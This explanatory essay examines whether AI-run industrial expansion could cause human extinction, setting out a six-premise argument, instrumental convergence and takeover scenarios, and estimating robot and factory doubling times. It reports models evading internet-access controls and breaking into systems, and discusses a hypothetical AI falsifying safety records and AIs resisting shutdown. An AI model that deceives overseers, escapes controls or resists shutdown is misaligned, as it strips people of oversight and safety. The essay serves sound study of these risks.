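# Could an AI-Driven Industrial Expansion Cause Human Extinction?

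## The argument, step by step

The industrial-expansion argument holds that artificial intelligence (AI) able to run robots and factories could cause human extinction, mostly as a side effect of growth. Industrial expansion here means the growth of factories, robots, mines and power plants under the direction of AI. People still do much of the work in these industries. The argument concerns what would happen if machines did all of it, including building more machines, and people could no longer stop them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt work on AI smarter than people, gives a blunt version in its position paper *The Problem*. *The Problem* compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass on a construction site, and says that self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months through its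 waste products and heat.

The argument has six premises:

1. AI comes to do the thinking work of industry, such as research, design and planning.
2. Robots come to do the physical work, from mining and building to repair.
3. Machines build more machines, so that each year's output adds to the next year's capacity without waiting for human workers.
4. People lose control of the process.
5. Its use of energy, land and matter makes the Earth unliveable for people.
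6. Nobody with the power to prevent this does so.

If all six steps hold, everyone dies. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a broader case about AI in the same way in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), with six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The format makes it easy to see which step a reader rejects, and how small doubts about each step compound. A reader who gives each of six steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give about a 26 per cent chance to all six being true.

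Companies might pursue what premises 1 to 3 describe for ordinary commercial reasons, and the result could be great wealth if people stayed in charge. The danger begins with premise 4. Premise 5 is largely physics, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and a planet can shed heat only by radiating it to space. Premise 6 covers both people, who might restrain the growth in time, and AI, which might leave people somewhere to live even if it were in full control.

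The events need not happen in the order of the premises. In MIRI's version, an AI far smarter than people gains the upper hand first and builds afterwards. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell a story in which the robots come first. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, some jurisdictions grant them legal rights, and from 2030 they join the workforce as legal persons. They soon become the main producers and consumers. Farming then becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Food runs short, pollution rises to levels that harm people but not machines, and most of the remaining humans die within a few years of the end of agriculture. Machines kill some violent protesters, but nobody sets out to kill humanity. The story is politically weak because voters in country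 after country would have to give up the farmland, or the power to protect it, while they still had the votes to refuse.

### What the terms mean

A *misaligned AI* is one whose goals seriously conflict with what its developers intended. An *AI takeover* happens when misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over what happens on Earth. *Disempowerment* is the lasting loss of people's ability to decide their own future, whether or not they survive. *Mass death* is the death of a large share of humanity, and *extinction* is the death of every human.

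Each of these steps can happen without the next. An AI running a mining company's machines might falsify safety records because it has learned to put output above everything else. It would be misaligned, but it would not have taken over anything. If copies of it later seized the world's power grids and armies, and engineers regained control after two years, there would have been a takeover without lasting disempowerment. If the engineers never regained control, but the machines stayed in the deserts and farmers went on farming, humanity would be disempowered but alive. If the machines then spread over the farmland, and billions starved while a few thousand people lived on in a sealed shelter, there would be mass death without extinction.

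Something like the first stage has already happened, in incidents that came nowhere near a takeover. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models, during a cybersecurity test, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the AI start-up Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, disclosed break-ins by its own Claude models. It first attributed these mainly to operational mistakes, and later put more emphasis on the models' recklessness and biased reasoning.

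Public discussion often fails to distinguish extinction from lesser catastrophes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Critch and Tsimerman's word "omnicide" covers the killing of all *or almost all* humans. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote in Scientific American that his team counted only a complete wipeout of the species. The difference matters a great deal for a physical argument, because an industry that ruins farming might kill most people fairly early in its growth, but to cause extinction it would also have to reach the people in the best-supplied shelter on the planet or outlast their supplies.

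### Why many goals lead to the same behaviour

The usual argument that an AI would keep building, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it, rests on *instrumental convergence*, a thesis that the philosopher Nick Bostrom put into its standard form. Some intermediate aims help with almost any final aim, so systems with very different final aims would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists the standard candidates: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Its example is a system that only computes digits of pi. That goal has nothing to do with people, but the system would still have reason to acquire more electricity and chips, because they would let it compute more digits, and to stop anyone from cutting its power, because it could not compute without it.

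This reasoning doesn't require an AI to fear death. MIRI's researchers illustrate this with Stockfish, a chess program that captures pieces only because captures help it win. If an AI's goal is to get a ball up a hill, they argue, a person who stands in the way or reaches for the off switch is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall.

Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines. In one example, an agent can enter a room on the right, enter a room on the left, or shut down. The room on the right leaves it more options than the room on the left, and once shut down, it stays shut down. Power is defined roughly as how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. A simplified case illustrates the result. If the agent can end up in any of ten final states, including shutdown, and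 each goal's reward for each state is set purely at random, then shutdown is best for one goal in ten and staying on is better for the other nine.

That is still far from showing that AI would conquer humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which value the distant future almost as much as the present will tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that they offer no extended argument for this. The conjectured behavior would lead to catastrophe if agents regarded fully disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown, but that is a strong assumption. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise finds that instrumental convergence needs substantial further assumptions to show that people would face catastrophic difficulty in shutting AI down. One such assumption is that AI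 has long-term goals. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-run effects of AI, notes that a system without such goals would be under less pressure to gain control of resources.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He finds some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing the agent's goals. He considers the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and an AI that already ran most of the world's industry might well be such an agent. Instrumental convergence therefore gives little guidance about how people would lose control, but more about what an AI would do with the world's industry afterward.

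Industrial expansion might not require a power-seeking AI. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, solar panels replace wheat because they are more profitable, and no machine has an insatiable goal.

### Three ways to die after a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates the reasons people might die if misaligned AI systems took over. Greenblatt describes the notes as "low-effort" and the topic as very speculative, but the distinctions are useful.

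An AI might kill people to take power or to keep it. A pandemic that cripples governments could make a takeover easier, and survivors could threaten an AI that did not yet have secure control. Greenblatt expects more deaths of this kind if the AI systems are relatively weak, because a weak system would have more trouble securing its position without violence. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people.

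Alternatively, people might die because of what the machines build. Greenblatt's examples include boiling the oceans, dismantling the biosphere for energy and materials, and killing people who get mildly in the way. This could happen without any hostility if the AI has effectively all the power, has uses for the Earth, and cares too little about people to give up the resources needed to keep them alive.

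Finally, an AI might want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to death, such as altering their minds beyond recognition without their consent. People feature heavily in the data and tasks used to train AIs, which could leave an AI with odd preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely to be a large factor.

The six premises concern death as a side effect of industry. Judging them requires knowing how fast factories can multiply, how much heat the Earth can shed, and how much an AI would give up by leaving people alone, rather than the biology and public health needed to judge whether an AI could kill everyone with a pathogen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI treat industrial expansion as the main way AI would cause extinction. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,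 they write that the most likely outcome of a rush to smarter-than-human AI is that the AI "consumes the Earth for resources". Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no reason to spare people would probably kill them this way, but he thinks many AIs would have some reason, and he puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at only about one in four.

### Where the idea came from

The worry about machines that multiply is older than computers. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) quotes Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), whose narrator contemplates industrial Manchester and finds "machines making machines" an awful mystery. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, influenced by Darwin, argued in a New Zealand newspaper that people were creating their own successors. He expected the machines to treat people kindly as long as they relied on people to feed them,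 repair them and produce their offspring, but he raised the possibility that they would one day reproduce without help. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) added that a society of different machines could reproduce together even if no machine could copy itself alone. An automated supply chain would have to reproduce in this way. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which brought the word "robot" into English, the robots also depend on people to reproduce. When they besiege the factory, the people inside can bargain only with the formula for making more robots. In S. Fowler Wright's story *Automata* (1929), the machines no longer need people. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the abstract how a machine could build a copy of itself, including its instructions.

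The idea of "grey goo" dates from the 1980s, when the American engineer Eric Drexler considered microscopic machines that copy themselves until they have consumed the living world. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015) still listed it among four plausible ways for a civilisation to destroy itself, alongside nuclear war, biological or chemical agents, and pollution. Grey goo only spreads; as Carlsmith observes, it lacks the agency and intelligence of a system that works to defeat containment. Bostrom's paperclip example, from 2003, added intelligence. In it, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, and people die along with everything else. A common reply is that a system clever enough to do this would be clever enough to know that nobody wanted it. Because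 the example was a thought experiment about goals, it did not include a growth rate, a supply chain or a heat budget, which the industrial argument has to supply.

### September 2026

The question spread beyond specialists in a single week. On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the core of his post: "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10 per cent. His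 colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the post had more than 150 million views by 10 September. Jan Leike's similar post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, doubts that a better argument explains the difference. He notes that opposition to data centres had grown over the year, so the warning reached an audience already hostile to the industry. He also points to "availability cascades", in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen with true warnings as easily as false ones, so the view count is not evidence for or against the warning. The attention did draw in politicians. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary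 as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development.

After Coxon and Hubinger said that AI could kill everyone, journalists wanted to know how. Axios's editors conceded that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". Critch and Tsimerman had faced the same question a year earlier, and had written their taxonomy because so many people responded to talk of extinction with "But how?" Some security specialists thought the known incidents called for a more familiar remedy. Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits told Hall that they had generally been security incidents and that better security practice might be a more achievable place to start, though he declined to predict the future. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, took up the question of how AI could kill everyone for Scripps News on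 17 September, and CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* covered it on television. Axios had already asked it most directly in its guide to how AI could kill us all: "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" The guide listed biological and chemical weapons, a cyberattack that cripples infrastructure, and a concentration of power that brings down civilisation, but it did not mention factories.

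## Estimating how fast robot factories could multiply

Whether factories belong on a list like that depends largely on speed. An industry that doubles every twenty years gives several successive governments time to notice trouble and respond, but one that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar tried to estimate the speed in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies what might follow if AI came to do most human work. They call it a "rough research note" and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. The warning is fair, because most of the numbers come from a few lines of arithmetic. The central estimate, that fully automated industry would double in about a year, has since held up well against better data. The estimates of how much faster growth could become are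 much less reliable.

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take over thinking work before physical work. Text and code supply plenty of training data, while data about physical tasks is expensive to gather. A company that has trained a capable AI can run millions of copies at once, but would need years to build millions of robots. They also estimate that efficiency doubles every one to four years for robot technology, about every two years for AI chips, and every year or less for AI algorithms. Their calculations therefore start from a world with cheap, abundant AI labour and today's machinery.

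### Three stages

In the earliest stage, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. A worker might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI watch the job and give advice, while other AI systems plan the factory and coordinate its suppliers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the increase in physical output by multiplying three gains: a factor of about 2 from bringing ordinary workers closer to the level of the best, about 3 from running every firm as well as the top firms, and about 2 from moving office workers into manual jobs. The product is 12, which they round to 10.

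Tenfold looks too high. Manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so there are not enough office workers to double the manual workforce. The gains from better workers and better firms also overlap, since good workers are one reason top firms are productive. A factor of 3 for better organisation is generous too. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses US government data to examine the same question in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). A manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets roughly 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps. The tenfold figure matters beyond a one-off gain before the robots arrive, because Davidson and Hadshar use some of the same productivity gains again when they estimate how fast the robots could multiply.

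Robots then take over the manual work, gradually at first, until no part of production needs people, which is the stage of fully autonomous factories. As in Butler's *Erewhon*, the machines would reproduce as a network rather than each robot copying itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid because existing equipment suits human bodies, but an economy without human workers could use other designs.

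The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures, ultimately atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar expect industry to move in this direction because small things are quicker to build. A small object has more surface area relative to its volume, so it can take in material faster for its mass, and bacteria do multiply faster than larger organisms. This is a good reason to think that tiny general-purpose builders would multiply quickly if they existed, but it isn't evidence that humans or AI could design them. The note refers readers to Drexler's books for that.

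### The first doubling

The note has two ways of estimating how quickly robots could double in number at the start of the autonomous stage. The better one begins with existing factories. In 2022, US manufacturing used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add about $2.6 trillion of value. If manufacturers had turned all of that output into new factories and machines, they would have needed 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about 2.1 years, to produce as much capital as they started with. (The note prints both figures in billions, which must be a slip, because Binder finds about $27 trillion of private capital across all US industries in data from the same official source. Its summary table also prints the fraction upside down, though the worked examples have it the right way up.)

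The simple division leaves out compounding. If every new machine were immediately used to make more machines, the stock would double in about 17 months. The division also leaves out wear, which lengthens the doubling time because some of the output has to replace worn-out equipment.

Davidson and Hadshar then make several corrections. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which slows growth a little. Human labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, and the robots that replace it would also cost money, but Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to more than make up for this. Finally, they suggest that superhumanly good management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, from two years to one year or less.

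Almost all of the improvement comes from the last correction, which has the least evidence. The gain from working around the clock is easier to check. In Binder's model, staffing every plant continuously, as in a wartime mobilisation, raises the maximum growth rate by about 40 per cent. Even running every machine 168 hours a week, without stopping for maintenance or cooling, only slightly more than doubles it.

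The note's other estimate is how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running day and night would work three times as many hours, and if skilled AI direction made each hour twice as productive, it would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that this is too fast, because the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Suppose manufacturers spread the cost of a factory over ten years. If robots and factories are both to double in one year, robot production has to cover the cost of a new factory in one year instead of ten, so the factory part of each robot's cost rises tenfold. With a two-year doubling time, it rises only fivefold. Even if the whole $100,000 were factory cost,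 a robot would then cost $500,000 and earn $480,000 over the two years, which is close to breaking even. New factories also take one or two years to build now, and a five-month doubling would require them within weeks. These corrections lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour shortens it again. If half the cost of a robot now pays for human thinking work, removing that half brings the doubling time back to about a year or less.

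Davidson and Hadshar rightly give this estimate less weight. It measures how soon a buyer would recover the price of a robot, which matches how fast robots can build more robots only while their work sells at human wages and their parts cost what they do today. Tens of millions of robots would push wages down and the price of parts up.

The estimate of "a year" is also less settled than the headline suggests. The main text puts the first doubling at "on the order of a year", but the appendix with the calculations concludes with "a few years". The appendix notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in about two years when demand was high. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

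William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who also work at Forethought, arrive at a similar range in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In their example, an automated factory can build another like it in two years, and three quarters of the factories are assigned to do so. The number of factories then grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years and doubles about every two and a half. They also do a version of the robot calculation, in which a $100,000 robot replaces five shifts of work at $50,000 a year each and costs $25,000 a year to run, so it pays for itself in less than six months. They regard that as achievable because outside investors would invest heavily in anything with such a return, at least until the market was saturated.

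Neither calculation covers the rest of the economy, and factories can't double for long unless mines, power stations and machine-tool makers grow as fast. Binder's study starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 kinds of business buys from all the others, and adds data on how much equipment each needs and how fast it wears out. He then uses a method developed by von Neumann to calculate how fast all these businesses could grow together if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it produced. With free labour and current working hours, the economy doubles every 1.1 years. When he adds the cost of robots and computers, more expensive mining and energy, and construction delays, but assumes that plants run around the clock, the doubling time is between nine months and 1.2 years. He gets a similar result for 18 other rich countries,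 using coarser data.

A doubling time of about a year is a reasonable estimate for a fully automated economy that devotes itself to growth, but a poor one for the first year or two after capable robots appear. This is because machinery makes up about 1 per cent of current US output and would have to make up about 17 per cent for the economy to grow at full speed. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. He also calculates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

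These results assume that machines can do every necessary job. Binder has not looked closely at advanced computer chips, which some readers expect to be the main bottleneck. A reader of Moorhouse's (2026) interview with him commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

### Why the doubling time might shrink

If technology didn't change, the number of robots would double at a steady pace. Davidson and Hadshar expect the pace to quicken because of the *experience curve*: a product's cost falls by a steady fraction each time total production doubles. Solar panels are the standard example. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, their price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. This means the price halved nearly eight times while capacity doubled about seventeen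 times.

Halving the cost of making robots doubles their growth rate and halves their doubling time. Suppose 1,000 robots and their factories can build 700 more robots in a year. If robots cost half as much to make, the same 1,000 can build 1,400.

The estimate then depends on how many times production must double to halve the cost. Davidson and Hadshar found no reliable figure for robots, so they borrowed from other industries. Halving the cost takes between 1 and 2.5 doublings for computer hardware and similar goods, between 2 and 10 for energy technologies, and between 1 and 10 for chemicals. One figure for the whole economy is 3 doublings. Computer chips needed only a fifth of a doubling, but they are a well-known exception. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the robot stock would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Some of the borrowed figures are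 based on research spending instead of units produced, so using them for robots means assuming that robot research doubles whenever the robot population does.

The table follows a stock of robots whose doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The last column, which is not in the note, shows the doubling time if each new machine takes three months to start work.

| Doublings | Size of stock at the end (start = 1) | Doubling time (days) | Years since start | Doubling time with a three-month delay (days) |
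|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 8 | 365 | 3.00 | 424 |
| 4–6 | 64 | 183 | 4.50 | 238 |
| 7–9 | 512 | 91 | 5.25 | 142 |
| 10–12 | 4,096 | 46 | 5.63 | 91 |
| 13–15 | 32,768 | 23 | 5.81 | 63 |
| 16–18 | 262,144 | 11 | 5.91 | 46 |
| 19–21 | 2,097,152 | 6 | 5.95 | 35 |

Without the delay, each group of three doublings takes half as long as the one before it, so the number of robots grows toward infinity as the elapsed time approaches six years. The limit would be two years if the growth rate doubled with every doubling of the stock, and ten years if it doubled with every five. Nothing physical grows to infinity, so at some point progress along the experience curve has to stop making growth faster.

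Delay is one reason it would, because the machines that start work today came from the smaller stock that existed when construction began. If *r* is the growth rate without any delay and *L* is the length of the delay, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = *r*·e^(−*gL*). When the delay is short compared with the doubling time, *g* is close to *r*. When the delay is long, Binder points out, making machines easier to make raises the growth rate only with the logarithm of the improvement. Between the top and bottom rows of the table, machines become 64 times easier to make, but with the delay, growth becomes only about twelve times faster. Binder expects new capital to wait about three months on average if robots build day and night and finish a plant in six months.

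The delay lengthens the run less than one might expect, from six years to about eight and a half, and the stock still grows two-million-fold.

### Flies, rats and solar panels

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate an upper limit on how fast robots could multiply. At 29°C a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in a week, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. In theory, two flies could therefore become 202 adults in eight days, a doubling time of a little over one day. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, can double their numbers in about six weeks under good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar exclude bacteria, which multiply much faster than either, as too simple to build anything complicated, and conclude that robot doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks.

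The word "limit" is odd here, because animals show only that a speed is possible, and evolution had no reason to reach the fastest speed that physics allows. The comparison needs to show that industry could multiply anywhere near as fast as flies do. MacAskill and Moorhouse also use fruit flies, along with duckweed, a floating plant that can double in less than 48 hours, though they say they are not confident that the economy would grow this fast. In an earlier 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the same sort of comparison supports a milder claim, that a machine economy might copy itself every few months.

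Flies are a poor guide to how fast an automated economy could grow. A fly eats sugar and protein that plants and yeast have already made, and a colony doubles in days only as long as somebody supplies that food. An automated economy would have to start from rock and sunlight, mining its own materials and generating its own power. Algae come closer to that, and the fastest double every couple of hours, but Binder observes that they can't generate electricity, hold a stable large structure or send energy over long distances. A fly also makes only more flies, whereas an economy has to reproduce furnaces, cranes, chip plants and power lines, each with its own supply chain, and the essential item that takes longest to reproduce limits the growth of the rest. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge part of this problem, noting that nobody can program a fly like a computer and that flies may be too limited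 to rebuild an economy.

They also test whether the planet would fill up with robots before growth became that fast. They treat energy as the limit, because using much more than the Earth gets from the Sun would overheat the planet. Five per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as human bodies, at 100 watts each. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far, so the stock could grow a billionfold, which is about 30 doublings. By then, the doubling time would be a few days if costs fall at the slowest rate, a few hours at the middle rate, and less than a second at the fastest. The last result shows that these curves are unreliable when extrapolated so far.

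The billionfold figure depends on counting humanoid robots, which are new and rare. But robots can't multiply without steel, cement and electrical transformers, which are long-established and common. Measured by energy use, industry is much nearer to the same ceiling. People now use the equivalent of about 0.01 per cent of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. Reaching 5 per cent would take 500-fold growth, or about nine doublings. If the doubling time started at one year and halved with every three doublings, it would fall only to about six weeks. If it halved with every five, it would fall to about three and a half months. Davidson and Hadshar accept the principle behind this objection. They write that a type of capital with a less favourable experience curve could slow everything else down, and that starting closer to the planet's limits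 would mean a lower maximum growth rate.

Engineering gives a better guide than animals do. Binder starts from the energy payback time, the time a power source needs to generate the energy used to build it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day has a payback time of ten days, and an economy that runs on such panels can't keep growing faster than the panels can replace themselves. Today's solar power has a payback time of roughly a year. Binder sketches a system meant to last only one year, with plastic-film panels that unroll across the ground and batteries based on iron ore. Its payback time would be about ten days, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission. Once he includes the factories and construction delays, his designs could double in nine to 23 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*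 that it can think of no other public example of this kind of engineering study.

Nobody has built such a system. One of its catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests and would need to last a year. Binder also thinks that robots and chips might limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are longer. He estimates a doubling time of four to eight months using only production methods that industry has used at some point since 1947, and choosing those that suit very cheap labour. Doubling in weeks needs technology that nobody has demonstrated at scale, and doubling in days probably needs something like nanotechnology.

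Forethought's researchers still take the faster estimates seriously. In a January 2026 Forethought podcast episode, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discussed the case for weekly doubling times and how natural resources might limit growth. They also discussed why the case for self-reinforcing improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, is that software that improves itself eventually runs short of computers to run on, whereas an industry that builds its own computers, factories and power stations can keep going until natural resources become scarce.

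### Mines that take years to open

One critic of the note objected that robot factories need raw materials to make more robot factories. Unlike factories, which can be built almost anywhere, mines have to be built where the minerals are. By the averages the critic cited, getting from exploration to a feasibility study takes more than a decade, planning and permits take another 1.8 years, and construction and start-up take another 2.6. If metal supply can respond only that slowly, the number of robots can't double every year for long.

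Davidson replied that the estimate already includes the cost of materials, because the value that industry adds includes the value of what it mines. He also asked how much of the delay comes from bureaucracy, which the note assumes is absent, and how much faster construction could go with crews working day and night and ten times the money. He mainly argued that robots could double in less than three years even if mines take three years to build. If robots double every year, there are eight times as many after three years, so builders can start eight times as many mines right away and have them ready when the robots need the metal. Mines would take a larger share of the robots' labour, but they cost much less than the rest of industry.

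The reply works for construction, provided that whoever directs the expansion starts digging years before the demand arrives. Binder's figures support the point about cost. Mining is about 1 per cent of output in his model, and even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed twenty times as much equipment for each tonne, the maximum growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year. Oil is a bigger problem, because expanding the economy fourfold would largely exhaust the world's reserves. Switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from about ten months to about a year and a half.

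The reply is weaker on exploration, because opening eight times as many copper mines requires knowing where the copper is. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper so far, and nearly all of it is still in use. According to Binder, doubling the world's capital stock with present methods would take roughly another 800 million tonnes, which known reserves of 980 million tonnes would cover. The next doubling would need 1,600 million tonnes more, bringing the total above all the copper that geologists have identified. An economy that doubled every year would reach that point within two years, long before a decade of exploration had produced results.

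MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the continental crust contains about 132 trillion tonnes of copper, thousands of times more than even a hundredfold expansion of energy use would require. Most of it is useless as ore because the average concentration is only 0.006 per cent. Below about 0.1 per cent, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and freeing them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting copper from ore. Replacing copper with aluminium is more practical, since aluminium is abundant and already used in most overhead power lines. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. A motor wound with aluminium is about 30 per cent larger.

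## What early automated industry would still need from people

All of these growth rates describe an economy in which machines already do every job. Robots today can do only a few jobs, and even if a company unveiled one that could do the rest, people would still have to build the first several million. People also run the mines, power stations and chip factories that AI depends on. An AI whose goal was to get rid of humanity would therefore have to wait until machines could replace these workers, and the argument depends a good deal on how long that would take.

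### The first ten million robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate for Epoch AI how quickly companies could make robots if demand suddenly became nearly unlimited. In their scenario, robots become able to do most manual work, and funding does not limit production. Human engineers, managers and factory workers remain in charge throughout. The estimate excludes robots that build more robots, which they expect to matter only once companies are using many capable robots. It therefore covers the years before the self-reinforcing growth described by Davidson and Hadshar could begin.

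Robot production starts from a low level. In 2025, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robot arms and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière put little weight on that trend because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Output of robot arms, a much older product, doubles about every eight years.

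Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly robot production could grow in two ways, the first of which uses past surges in demand. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards, so the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of about 2.2. For Soviet tanks, the factor was about 1.4. Denain and Rivière assume that by the end of 2027 companies will be making 200,000 humanoid robots a year, with output doubling every nine months (about 2.5-fold growth a year). If a surge in demand then raises that yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, output would reach 10 to 30 million a year after three years.

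The top of that range is hard to believe. It requires output to grow about 5.5-fold a year for three years, faster than any surge in the study's comparison. The fastest was American synthetic rubber, which grew 4.65-fold a year from almost nothing.

The other approach, which gives lower figures, is to look for whatever would run out first. With unlimited money, a company in China could probably build a robot factory in six to nine months. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, although converting an existing car plant takes only six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with some 40,000 people to build them and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them. The estimate of floor space relies on a generous figure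 for the capacity of one robot factory, Agility's RoboFab. It makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year, but Denain and Rivière count it as able to make about 6,000, which is 60 per cent of its target. They point out that car factories achieve a similar output for their size.

Most parts of a humanoid robot are plentiful. The exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint that turns fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40. The design in the study uses six of the planetary type, which carries heavy loads in joints such as the hip. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for only 500,000 humanoids even if none went to other uses. Supply of another type, common in elbows, limits production to the same number. Suppliers could expand, because reducers need accuracy in micrometres rather than nanometres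 and don't need a clean room. Current plans point to a fourfold increase in output by 2030, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase it 10- to 30-fold. Better hands would use some of the extra supply. Tesla's latest humanoid has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

Denain and Rivière conclude that companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. These estimates are for a surge that begins at the end of 2027. If robots that can do most manual work arrive in 2032 instead, the dates slip by at least the delay in demand, less any time saved by what suppliers have built in the meantime.

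Ten million robots would still be few compared with the world's workforce of roughly 3 billion people. Matching that number would take a 300-fold increase, or a little over eight doublings. The table shows how long this would take at three speeds: the recent pace for humanoids, the one-year estimate for a fully automated economy, and Denain and Rivière's average for all kinds of robot. It also shows the time to reach 1 billion robots, which could work about as many hours as 3 billion people if they ran day and night.

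| Doubling time | Years from 10 million to 1 billion robots | Years from 10 million to 3 billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 1 year | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| 3 years | 19.9 | 24.7 |

If robot production reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030, the number of robots in use would pass 10 million in 2031 and reach 3 billion around 2035, 2039 or 2056.

### What robots can do now

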